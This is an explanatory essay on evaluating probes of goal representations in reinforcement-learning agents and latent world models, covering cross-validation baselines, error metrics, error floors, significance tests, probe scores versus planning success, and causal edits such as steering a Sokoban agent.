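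The same effect appears in real data. Poldrack (2012), in *The perils of leave-one-out crossvalidation for individual difference analyses*, reports that after shuffling the outcomes in brain-imaging data, leave-one-out predictions had a substantial negative correlation with the actual values instead of none. As an example, Poldrack read data points off the plot of a study in which brain responses correlated at 0.37 with later weight gain, and tried several kinds of cross-validation on them. The significance threshold was the correlation that only 5% of shuffled data sets exceeded.

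| Method | Correlation with real outcomes | Average with shuffled outcomes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.15 |
| Four folds | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| Four folds, balanced to have similar data | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.21 |

The balanced folds gave the highest correlation, but it was the only one that was not significant. When Poldrack fixed the regression's intercept at zero, which removes much of the bias, the balanced correlation rose to 0.26 and became significant. For a goal probe with a task-level split, shuffling the goals shows the score an uninformative probe would get, which is the right baseline for the real score.

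### Correlation ignores scale and offset

Suppose the true targets are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and a probe predicts 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The correlation is 1, but the RMSE is 0.68 and R² is −1.8. In general,

R² = r² − (s_ŷ/s_y − r)² − (m/s_y)²,

where r is the correlation, s_ŷ and s_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the goals, and m is the average error. The second term is the loss from predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together, and the third is the loss from predictions that are too high or too low overall. In the example they cost 0.64 and 2.16.

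A least-squares probe tested on data like its training data has little offset or scale error, so r² (the squared correlation) and R² nearly agree. They can differ greatly when the experimenter applies the probe to new conditions without refitting it. If the correlation is high but R² is low, the old probe still ranks the goals correctly but needs recalibrating. If the correlation is low, the probe's direction in the representation no longer tracks the goal, and rescaling its output won't help.

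### Average errors and errors per task

Because RMSE squares the errors, a few large ones can dominate it. If a probe is exactly right on 90% of test examples and wrong by 1.0 on the rest, its RMSE is 0.32 and its mean absolute error is 0.10. A probe that is always wrong by 0.2 scores 0.20 on both, so it is better by RMSE but worse by mean absolute error. Both rankings are valid, but an experimenter who expects occasional failures, such as those near the point where an angle wraps around, should report both metrics. The kernel probe that had an RMSE of about 24° on raw angles has a mean absolute error of only 5°.

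Per-task errors are even more informative. An RMSE of about 0.18 over 20 tasks could mean that every task is off by 0.18, or that one is off by 0.8 and the other 19 by 0.05. In the second case, a policy that relied on the representation would probably do well on all but one task.

For each task, the squared error also splits into two parts: the squared difference between the average prediction and the true goal, and the variance of the predictions around their average. Using more transitions per context usually reduces the variance, but it doesn't necessarily bring the average prediction closer to the goal, since the encoder may have put the task in the wrong place.

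### Goals with two coordinates

In Ant-Goal, the label is a location, and Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues do not explain how they combine the errors in its two coordinates. The in-distribution goals lie on semicircles with radii of 0.8 and 1.2, and the out-of-distribution goals lie on one with a radius of 1.6. If the squared error is averaged over the two coordinates, a constant prediction has an error of 0.75 for evenly spread goals, and ER-TRL's linear error of 0.462 gives an R² of 0.62. If the error is the straight-line distance to the goal, the constant prediction has an error of 1.06, and R² is 0.81.

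The definition of R² also matters. The semicircles face forwards, so the goals vary about twice as much from side to side (a standard deviation of 0.95) as from back to front (0.46). A probe that predicts the sideways coordinate perfectly and a constant for the other has an R² of 0.81 if the squared errors and variances are summed across coordinates before computing R², but 0.50 if R² is computed for each coordinate and then averaged. Straight-line distance is the natural error for a location, and separate R² values for each coordinate show whether the probe has missed one.

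### The error floor

Some of a probe's error may be unavoidable because the context doesn't determine the goal. The lowest RMSE that any probe on any encoder could reach is

floor = √E[Var(y | c)],

where Var(y | c) is the variance of the goals that remain possible given the context c, weighted by their probabilities.

In the cheetah example, a transition with speed v and reward r can fit two targets, v ± |r|. Suppose speeds and targets are both spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the policy that collects the data ignores the target. Half the time, only one of the two candidates lies in the range, so the transition determines the target. Otherwise, both do, and the best guess is halfway between them, which is wrong by |r|. The average squared error is 1/48, so the lowest achievable RMSE is 0.144. This is half the constant baseline's RMSE of 0.289, and it limits R² to 0.75. A probe with an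 R² of 0.70 on single transitions would therefore be close to the best possible result.

Averaging over a context lowers the floor a great deal. Imagine an encoder that outputs the best guess for each transition. Over a long context, these guesses average

1.5 + 0.75(v* − 1.5),

which is a straight line, so a linear probe fitted to such averages can recover v*. With 100 independent transitions, the context size for the cheetah in the ER-TRL study, its RMSE would be about 0.017. But a probe fitted to single transitions and then applied to the averages would predict speeds too close to 1.5. Its RMSE would be about 0.07, even though its predictions had a correlation of almost 1 with the targets.

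When the reward function and dynamics are known, an experimenter can estimate the floor by simulation:

1. Draw many candidate goals from the range of tasks.
2. For one context, calculate how probable its rewards and next states are under each candidate. Without noise, this means keeping only the candidates that fit.
3. Compute the variance of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities.
4. Repeat for many contexts, average the variances and take the square root.

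This calculation leaves out the information in the actions, so the true floor is lower if each task had its own expert. In Cheetah-Vel, where test speeds run from 0.5 to 2.5, the floor for single transitions would be about 0.29 if the logged speeds were spread evenly over that range and unrelated to the target. Four of the five encoders have linear errors below that, between 0.16 and 0.18. If the probe read single transitions, as it seems to have, the logged speeds must not have fit that assumption. They may have been related to the target, or the cheetah may often have run more slowly than any possible target, in which case the reward is consistent with only one target.

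In simple enough settings, the lowest possible error can be calculated exactly. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trains small networks to predict the next step of a random walker that must reach a fixed endpoint. It computes the lowest possible prediction loss from the walker's exact probabilities and finds that the transformers reach it. To predict the walker's position from activations, the study mostly uses single activations, because the network processes individual sequences. To predict activations from position and time, it averages them over all the paths that reach the same place at the same time, since position and time can't explain differences between those paths. A goal probe requires a similar choice, and the natural one is the vector that the policy receives.

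### What the ± covers

The spread of a probe's error depends on what the experimenter repeated.

| Repeated step | What a significant difference supports |
|---|---|
| Refitting the probe or sampling new transitions | one trained encoder scores better than another on these tasks |
| Retraining the encoders from new random seeds | one training method gives better scores on these tasks |
| Drawing new test tasks | the difference holds for other goals from the same ranges |

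OfflinePEARL's error in Humanoid-Dir was 1.3596 ± 0.0000, which suggests that the repetitions in the ER-TRL study used the same tasks in the same proportions. If the vectors are constant, the error depends only on the labels, so the test labels can hardly have changed between repetitions. Drawing 20 new goals each time would have changed the error by about 0.08. Even a new random split of the same 20,000 samples would have changed it by about 0.01, because the number of test samples from each task would vary.

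Refits also share most of their data, so an ordinary t-test treats them as more independent than they are. *Machine learning approaches linking brain function to behavior* uses a corrected version for repeated cross-validation,

t = x̄ / √[ (1/(k·r) + n_test/n_train) · σ̂² ],

where x̄ is the average difference between two models' scores, σ̂² is the variance of those differences, k is the number of folds and r the number of repetitions. An ordinary t-test omits n_test/n_train. With five folds and ten repetitions, the term in round brackets is 0.27 instead of 0.02, so t is 3.7 times smaller. More repetitions shrink only the first part, 1/(k·r), whereas in the ordinary test they can make almost any difference significant without new data. If the folds contain whole tasks, the corrected test gives a rough answer about new tasks. If they contain samples from familiar tasks, it doesn't.

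According to *Guidelines for filling out the REFORMS checklist*, a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, researchers should justify their choice of statistical test and check its assumptions. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues report using a t-test at p < 0.05, but readers can't check whether its assumption of independence holds without knowing what they repeated.

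## Does the agent use the goal information that a probe reads, and is that understanding?

A sound data split and a measured baseline make a probe's score trustworthy, but the score describes only the stored vectors. The agent processes those vectors with its own components, such as a policy network or a planner, which may work quite differently from a regression model an experimenter fits afterwards.

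### Decodable, readable and used

An agent uses the goal information in its task representation only if changing that information changes its behaviour accordingly. Suppose one of the 20 coordinates of a cheetah's task representation is the target speed divided by 1,000. A linear probe with standardised inputs recovers the target perfectly, but the coordinate varies only between 0.001 and 0.002, so a policy network with weights of ordinary size would hardly respond to it. If the coordinate ran from 1 to 2 instead, the policy could use it easily, but the cheetah would still ignore the target if training had left the policy's weights on that coordinate at zero.

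If the agent uses the goal information in z, then some function can decode the goal from z. For example, if the cheetah's speed follows the target through z, the policy itself extracts the target from z. A particular probe may still miss this information, as a linear probe only partly recovers a direction encoded on a circle. However, a high probe score does not guarantee that the agent can read the information, or that it does.

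### Four world models with the same probe scores

The clearest example of decodable information in an unhelpful form comes from *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, in which Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained several versions of LeWorldModel. Its encoder turns a camera image into a vector of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates how that vector will change under a sequence of actions. There is no policy network. Instead, a planner encodes an image of the desired scene as z_g, tries 300 action sequences and gives each the cost

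‖ẑ − z_g‖²,

where ẑ is the vector that the predictor expects at the end of the sequence. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, samples 300 new ones around them and repeats this 30 times. The only thing it reads from the representation is distance.

The main task was PushT, in which the agent pushes a block to a given position and angle. The versions differ only in their training losses. One has an extra loss for predicting the action from two successive vectors (inverse dynamics). Another, DA-LeWM, has that loss and one for predicting a demonstrator's action from the current vector and the goal vector. "All heads" also has losses for reward and value, though Wang and colleagues warn that the targets for those two losses were wrong. A control version lacks the regulariser that stops all images from collapsing to similar vectors.

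| Version | State, R² | Action, R² | Action from goal, R² | Rank correlation of costs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| All heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7% |
| No regulariser | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.031 | 2.0% |

Apart from the collapsed control, the linear probes' scores differ by at most 0.03, while success rates range from 49% to 93%. None of these probes predicts a goal label. But the goal is an image that passes through the same encoder, so the state probe's score also indicates how well a probe could decode the goal scene.

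A linear probe can't detect that a representation's coordinates are badly scaled for planning, because fitting the probe adjusts its weights to compensate. Suppose two coordinates give a block's position east and north of the goal in centimetres. One plan leaves the block 3 cm too far east and 1 cm too far north, and another leaves it 1 cm east and 2 cm north. The distances from the goal are 3.2 and 2.2, so a planner that minimizes distance correctly picks the second plan. If the north coordinate is multiplied by 10, a least-squares probe fitted to the new coordinates divides its weight on north by 10 and makes the same predictions as before. But the distances become 10.4 and 20.0, so the planner picks the worse plan.

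Wang and colleagues call the missing property decision-metric alignment, which means that the planner's costs rank plans in the same order as their real outcomes. They state a condition under which this holds. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L, and the predictor's final vector is off by at most ε. A plan with real cost C then has a latent cost (the distance before squaring, which gives the same ranking) between μC − ε and LC + ε. Plan i is certain to rank ahead of a worse plan j if

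μCⱼ > LCᵢ + 2ε.

If L is twice μ, the order of plans i and j is guaranteed only when plan j's cost is more than twice plan i's, even with perfect predictions. As the planner narrows its search, the remaining plans become more alike and the guarantee no longer holds.

To measure the property, they ran 64 random plans in the simulator for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, and computed the rank correlation between latent and real costs. The average was 0.28 for LeWorldModel and 0.41 to 0.42 for the versions with action losses. They also measured it during the search, on 15 other pairs. LeWorldModel's correlation fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.23 halfway and 0.04 among the final 30 plans, and DA-LeWM's fell from 0.54 to 0.25 and −0.01. The action losses therefore help the planner find the right region, but no version can rank the best plans within it.

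The rank correlation explains only part of the difference in success. It is 0.420 for the version that succeeds 64% of the time and 0.412 for the one that succeeds 93% of the time. One reason may be that the block's angle barely affects the real cost, which adds up squared errors in positions, velocities and the angle without weighting them. Success requires a combined position error below 20 units and an angle error below 20°, but turning the block by half a circle (3.14 radians) would raise a cost of 20 only to about 20.2.

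The small differences between probe scores may not be pure noise. The R² for actions rises from 0.86 to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.89 as success rises, but each version was trained only once, so that order might not recur. The differences in success come from the same single runs, after only one pass through the training data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reaches 98.7% success, compared with 96% for the published LeWorldModel, so much of DA-LeWM's advantage seems to be faster learning. Still, the probe scores after one pass did not indicate that LeWorldModel would fail half the time.

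### A perfect probe on a broken model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider created failures with known causes. In a cart-pole swing-up task, they used the true simulator as the planner's model and added noise in different places. They compared the reward with probe scores and with latent rollout consistency (LRC), which is the R² between the vectors a model predicts for a future time and those it computes from what actually happens.

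| Construction | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| true state as the representation, noisy dynamics | 1 | 1 | reward and LRC fall |
| invertibly scrambled state, noisy dynamics | poor even without noise | 1 | reward and LRC fall |
| state recovered from the scrambled version by a noisy encoder, exact dynamics | stays high | stays high | LRC collapses, reward can stay high |

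When the representation is the true state, the probe is perfect by construction, so this result is a logical point rather than a discovery. The planner depends on predictions of the future, which a probe of the present vector doesn't test. If the state is left scrambled, a linear probe would also wrongly indicate a fault when there is no noise and the planner works well. The noisy encoder shows that LRC can raise false alarms too, since small errors grow over a long prediction before they affect the reward.

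Trained models behaved similarly. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave an image-based LeWorldModel the true velocities, the velocity decoding error fell from about 10% to 1% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The reward rose only from 151 to 178, while a model that received the full state directly reached 757.

They also tested two planning costs on the same LeWorldModel vectors. The usual cost was the distance to the goal vector. For the other, a small frozen network decoded the physical state from each predicted vector, and the planner measured the distance in that state. Planning on the decoded state earned more reward, so the vectors contained useful information that the distance between them did not capture. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of decoding, because the decoded cost also adds up errors along the whole path and uses weights chosen for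 each task, while the usual cost uses only the endpoint.

### A reproduction that fits the pattern in part

In another, independent test, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel for TwoRoom, a task in which a dot must reach a goal in two rooms joined by a door. One model received only one of every five actions during training, because the released configuration files did not specify how to combine them. Another received all five, along with corrected input scaling. Linear probes predicted the dot's position almost equally well from the two models, with an R² of 0.9977 and 0.9971 respectively, but the corrected model's prediction error was 36 times smaller.

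Planning success varied just as widely. Singh compared an earlier faulty model, the original released model and the corrected one. For goals 25 frames ahead, the models succeeded 78%, 84% and 94% of the time, respectively. For goals 100 frames ahead, with the same limit of 50 steps, they succeeded 54%, 12% and 20% of the time. Position probes reached an R² of about 0.99 in every configuration Singh trained, so probe scores could not have predicted either set of results.

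As with PushT, probe scores did not track success, but Singh's evidence doesn't point to distances as the cause. In one early model, vectors for places in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart as vectors for equally distant places in the same room, so the representation did reflect the wall. On distant goals, the two more accurate models tended to overshoot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent acting at random. Singh doesn't know why. Those two models also used three past frames, while the other used one, and each model was trained only once.

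Two of Singh's mishaps show that a probe can miss changes that affect an agent's planning. For three training runs, Singh tested planning on a 32-pixel imitation of the environment that looked almost identical to the real one. The model's vectors for these images were about 25 times as far from the training vectors as those were from each other, and planning did worse than chance. The probe's score stayed at 0.99 because Singh had fitted and tested it on real images. In the second case, recomputing the stored statistics of one normalisation layer changed a model's prediction loss by less than 2% but reversed the outcome of seven of 50 planning episodes. Singh's probe standardised its inputs, so it could not detect a change in their scale.

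### When regression error does track control

In an older study, *Towards Learning Controllable Representations of Physical Systems* (2020), Haninger, Vicente Garcia and Krüger found the opposite. They simulated a robot that puts a peg into a hole whose position changes between attempts. They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on wrist-camera images and force-sensor readings. Then they trained reinforcement-learning agents on the compressed vectors, with ten random seeds for each of two algorithms.

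The probe was a network with two hidden layers that predicted the robot's position and velocity and the position of the hole, which is a goal label here. Lower probe error for an encoder correlated strongly with better performance by the agent that used it. An estimate of the mutual information between the encoder's vectors and the true state correlated with performance about as strongly.

Unlike in PushT, Haninger and colleagues trained each policy on the vectors themselves. A network can learn to rescale a coordinate or straighten a curve, so the form of the information affects it less than it affects a planner that only measures distances. Agents with context encoders are more like the peg-in-hole robot in this respect.

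The encoders Haninger and colleagues compared also differed more than those in the PushT study. They changed the strength of a penalty that limits how much information the vectors can hold, from 10 to 0.1, and this had a large effect on both probe error and performance. In the PushT study, all four working versions kept the state information, so there was little difference for the probe to detect. The probe did detect missing information, as in the version without a regulariser. So a probe is more useful for finding an encoder that has lost goal information than for ranking encoders that have all kept it.

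The peg-in-hole result covers only one task, with 25 hole positions in the encoders' training data, and Haninger and colleagues do not mention excluding any position entirely from the probe's training data. The probe error they report also combines errors in the hole position and the robot's own state, which the agents received separately. In the ER-TRL study, where the probes predicted the goal alone, lower probe error was only loosely associated with higher return.

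### Changing the representation to test use

A correlation between probe scores and returns across encoders doesn't show that any one agent uses its goal information. Belinkov notes that people usually conclude from a good probe score that the model has learned information relevant to the property. Two 2021 studies of language models helped distinguish learning such information from using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on sentence-comparison data in which a property such as tense could not help with the answer, and probes still decoded that property well above chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from a model's vectors and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions.

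To test use, an experimenter has to change the representation and run the agent. One way is to edit it along the probe's direction. If the probe predicts ŷ = w·z + b and the experimenter wants it to predict y′, the smallest sufficient change is

z′ = z + [(y′ − ŷ) / ‖w‖²] · w.

For the cheetah, an experimenter would write several target speeds into z in this way, hold z fixed so that the encoder can't overwrite the edit, and measure how fast the cheetah runs. The slope of actual speed against written speed would be about 1 if the policy uses the information fully and 0 if it doesn't use it.

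A slope below 1 can be misleading, because the probe's weights are fitted to predict the goal and may not match how z changes when the goal changes. Suppose z₁ is the target plus a disturbance and z₂ is the disturbance alone. The perfect probe is z₁ − z₂. To raise its prediction by 0.3, the formula adds 0.15 to z₁ and subtracts 0.15 from z₂, whereas a real change of target would add 0.3 to z₁ and leave z₂ alone. A policy that reads only z₁ would therefore respond to only half of the intended change. Moving z by the difference between the average vectors of two tasks avoids this problem, though that difference may include other things that vary between the tasks. Large edits can also produce vectors unlike any the policy met in training, and the agent's behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the goal. Edits of the same size in random directions can be used to estimate how much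 of the effect comes from altering z at all.

Another test is to remove the information. With centred vectors, subtracting the component along w,

z′ = z − [(w·z) / ‖w‖²] · w,

makes the probe predict the mean goal for every context. If the agent carries on as before, it may have had a second source. For example, if z₁ is the target and z₂ is a noisier copy, the least-squares probe gives all its weight to z₁. Removing z₁ defeats that probe but leaves z₂ for the policy. The remedy is to refit the probe and remove its new direction until no linear probe works, but a kernel probe may still succeed even then. The opposite mistake is to remove too much. If each logged ant walks towards its own target, the direction that encodes the target may also encode the ant's velocity, and losing the velocity could make it stumble.

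The third test is to swap whole activations between runs. This is easy with a context encoder, because all the information from the context reaches the policy through one vector, z. The experimenter computes z from a context with a target speed of 1.8 and gives it to a cheetah whose own target is 1.2. If the cheetah runs at 1.8, z controls its speed. The edit is also realistic, because the encoder produced z. But the swap transfers everything in z, including any information about the habits of the policy that collected the context, so it doesn't show that the feature the probe found is responsible. A swap may also have no effect even though the agent uses the information, if the information can reach the output by several routes. This probably happened when Arghal and colleagues patched single layers of GPT-OSS-20B.

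Return alone can't replace these tests. OfflinePEARL had the highest out-of-distribution return in Humanoid-Dir, although its vector apparently contained no information about the direction.

### Steering an agent in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes with edits on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no separate model of the game. Its network has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times per move.

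For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was one of four directions or "never". A linear probe given only the agent's 32 activations for that square did far better than one given the square's raw contents, and adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the agent was refining a plan.

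To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares along the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads onto the long route at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The two routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half.

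| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were similar in length to the probe vectors. They were an important control, since in five of the six comparisons they sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, presumably because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Results also varied greatly from one random vector to another, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. The probe vectors still did much better in most cases, and in the published examples the decoded plan changed as well as the moves. Their weakest result was for the box's route in the first layer, where they succeeded 56%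 of the time, against 32% for the random vectors. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of 25 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate levels would.

These edits show that the vectors can steer the agent along a route it would not otherwise choose. They don't show that the agent needs the vectors in ordinary play, and testing that would require removing them. Bush and colleagues also predicted the agent's own future moves rather than a goal label. Those moves are likely to be connected with whatever drives the agent's behaviour. A goal label describes the task, and the agent may have inferred the goal wrongly or not at all.

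### Representing a goal and getting it wrong

Philosophers of cognitive science usually hold that an internal state must do more than correlate with something to represent it. Shea, for instance, describes representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in processes that serve some task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned such ideas into criteria that researchers can test with probes and edits. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

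Representations should explain failures as well as successes, so it matters that they can be wrong. In Harding's account, a representation is wrong when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property the input lacks. An encoder that infers the target direction from the ant's velocity could easily make this error, and the incorrect vector would then explain why the ant walks in the wrong direction.

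In ER-TRL's Ant-Dir results, the linear probe's R² of about 0.89 meets the information criterion, at least for tasks the probe has seen. The evidence that the agent uses this information is indirect. Out of distribution, the return falls by 27 points when the agent gathers its own context. The context can affect the policy only through z, so the policy must respond to something in z, but this may not be the goal information that the probe decodes.

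Nobody has tested for misrepresentation there, and RMSE, the usual score, is badly suited to detecting it. Suppose the target is 60° and the probe predicts 20°. If the ant walks at 20°, the probe has correctly decoded a mistaken representation. If the ant walks at 60°, the representation was probably right and the probe decoded it incorrectly. RMSE counts both as an error of 40°. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by checking, in the contexts with the largest probe errors, whether the ant's direction follows the prediction or the true goal.

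*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the requirement of use but argues that misrepresentation shouldn't be one of the three criteria, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that tying the criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. For the ant, Harding's criteria would show that z represents the direction for the purpose of walking there, and a different task would need a new test.

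As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, another group of theories belongs to a long tradition that treats representation as a matter of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire, and this would make probes directly relevant. In the strict version associated with the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that the target is 20° only if the target really is 20°, so the state can't misrepresent the target. Looser versions allow mistakes. But carrying information seems too weak a standard for a goal probe, because the recorded transitions contain at least as much information about the goal as z does. By that standard, a log file of those transitions would represent the goal even if no agent ever read it.

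### Monitoring without use

An engineer who only wants to monitor an agent may not care whether z represents anything. A display of the cheetah's decoded target is useful if it is usually right, whether or not the agent uses the goal information. The peg-in-hole study gives some support to this view, because regression error helped predict which encoders would work well, even without a test of whether the agent used that information.

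Whether decoding is enough depends on what the engineer wants to predict. Suppose an ant's encoder has learned only to copy the ant's current velocity. A probe on z will predict where the ant is about to walk, and on expert logs it will also predict the target. If the ant sets off in the wrong direction, the same probe still predicts its next steps but gives the wrong target. To predict behaviour, it makes more sense to fit the probe to what the agent later does, as Bush and colleagues did, than to the true goal.

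Monitoring also requires the connection between the decoded feature and the behaviour to hold for unfamiliar targets and for contexts the agent gathered itself, which a sample-level score on logged data doesn't establish. Evidence that the policy uses the feature helps, because the two should then usually change together, whereas a feature that merely accompanied the behaviour in the logs could stop matching it at any time. If the engineer wants to correct the agent by editing z, the policy must use the feature.

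Meeting all three of Harding's criteria is not enough for understanding in the everyday sense. A thermostat's sensor carries information about the room's temperature, controls the heating and gives a false reading when someone puts a lamp beside it. Because the criteria apply to components of a system, the sensor can count as representing the temperature even if the thermostat understands nothing.

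Understanding a goal plausibly also requires the agent to be able to use the same goal information in many different ways. An experimenter could write a target speed of 1.8 into z and start the cheetah from rest, then at a speed of 2.5, then with heavier legs than it had in training. A policy that had learned only a fixed gait for each value of z would probably fail some of these tests. There would be more reason to say that a policy understands its goal if it sped up, braked and adjusted its stride to reach 1.8, although there is no agreed number of tests that would be enough to show this.
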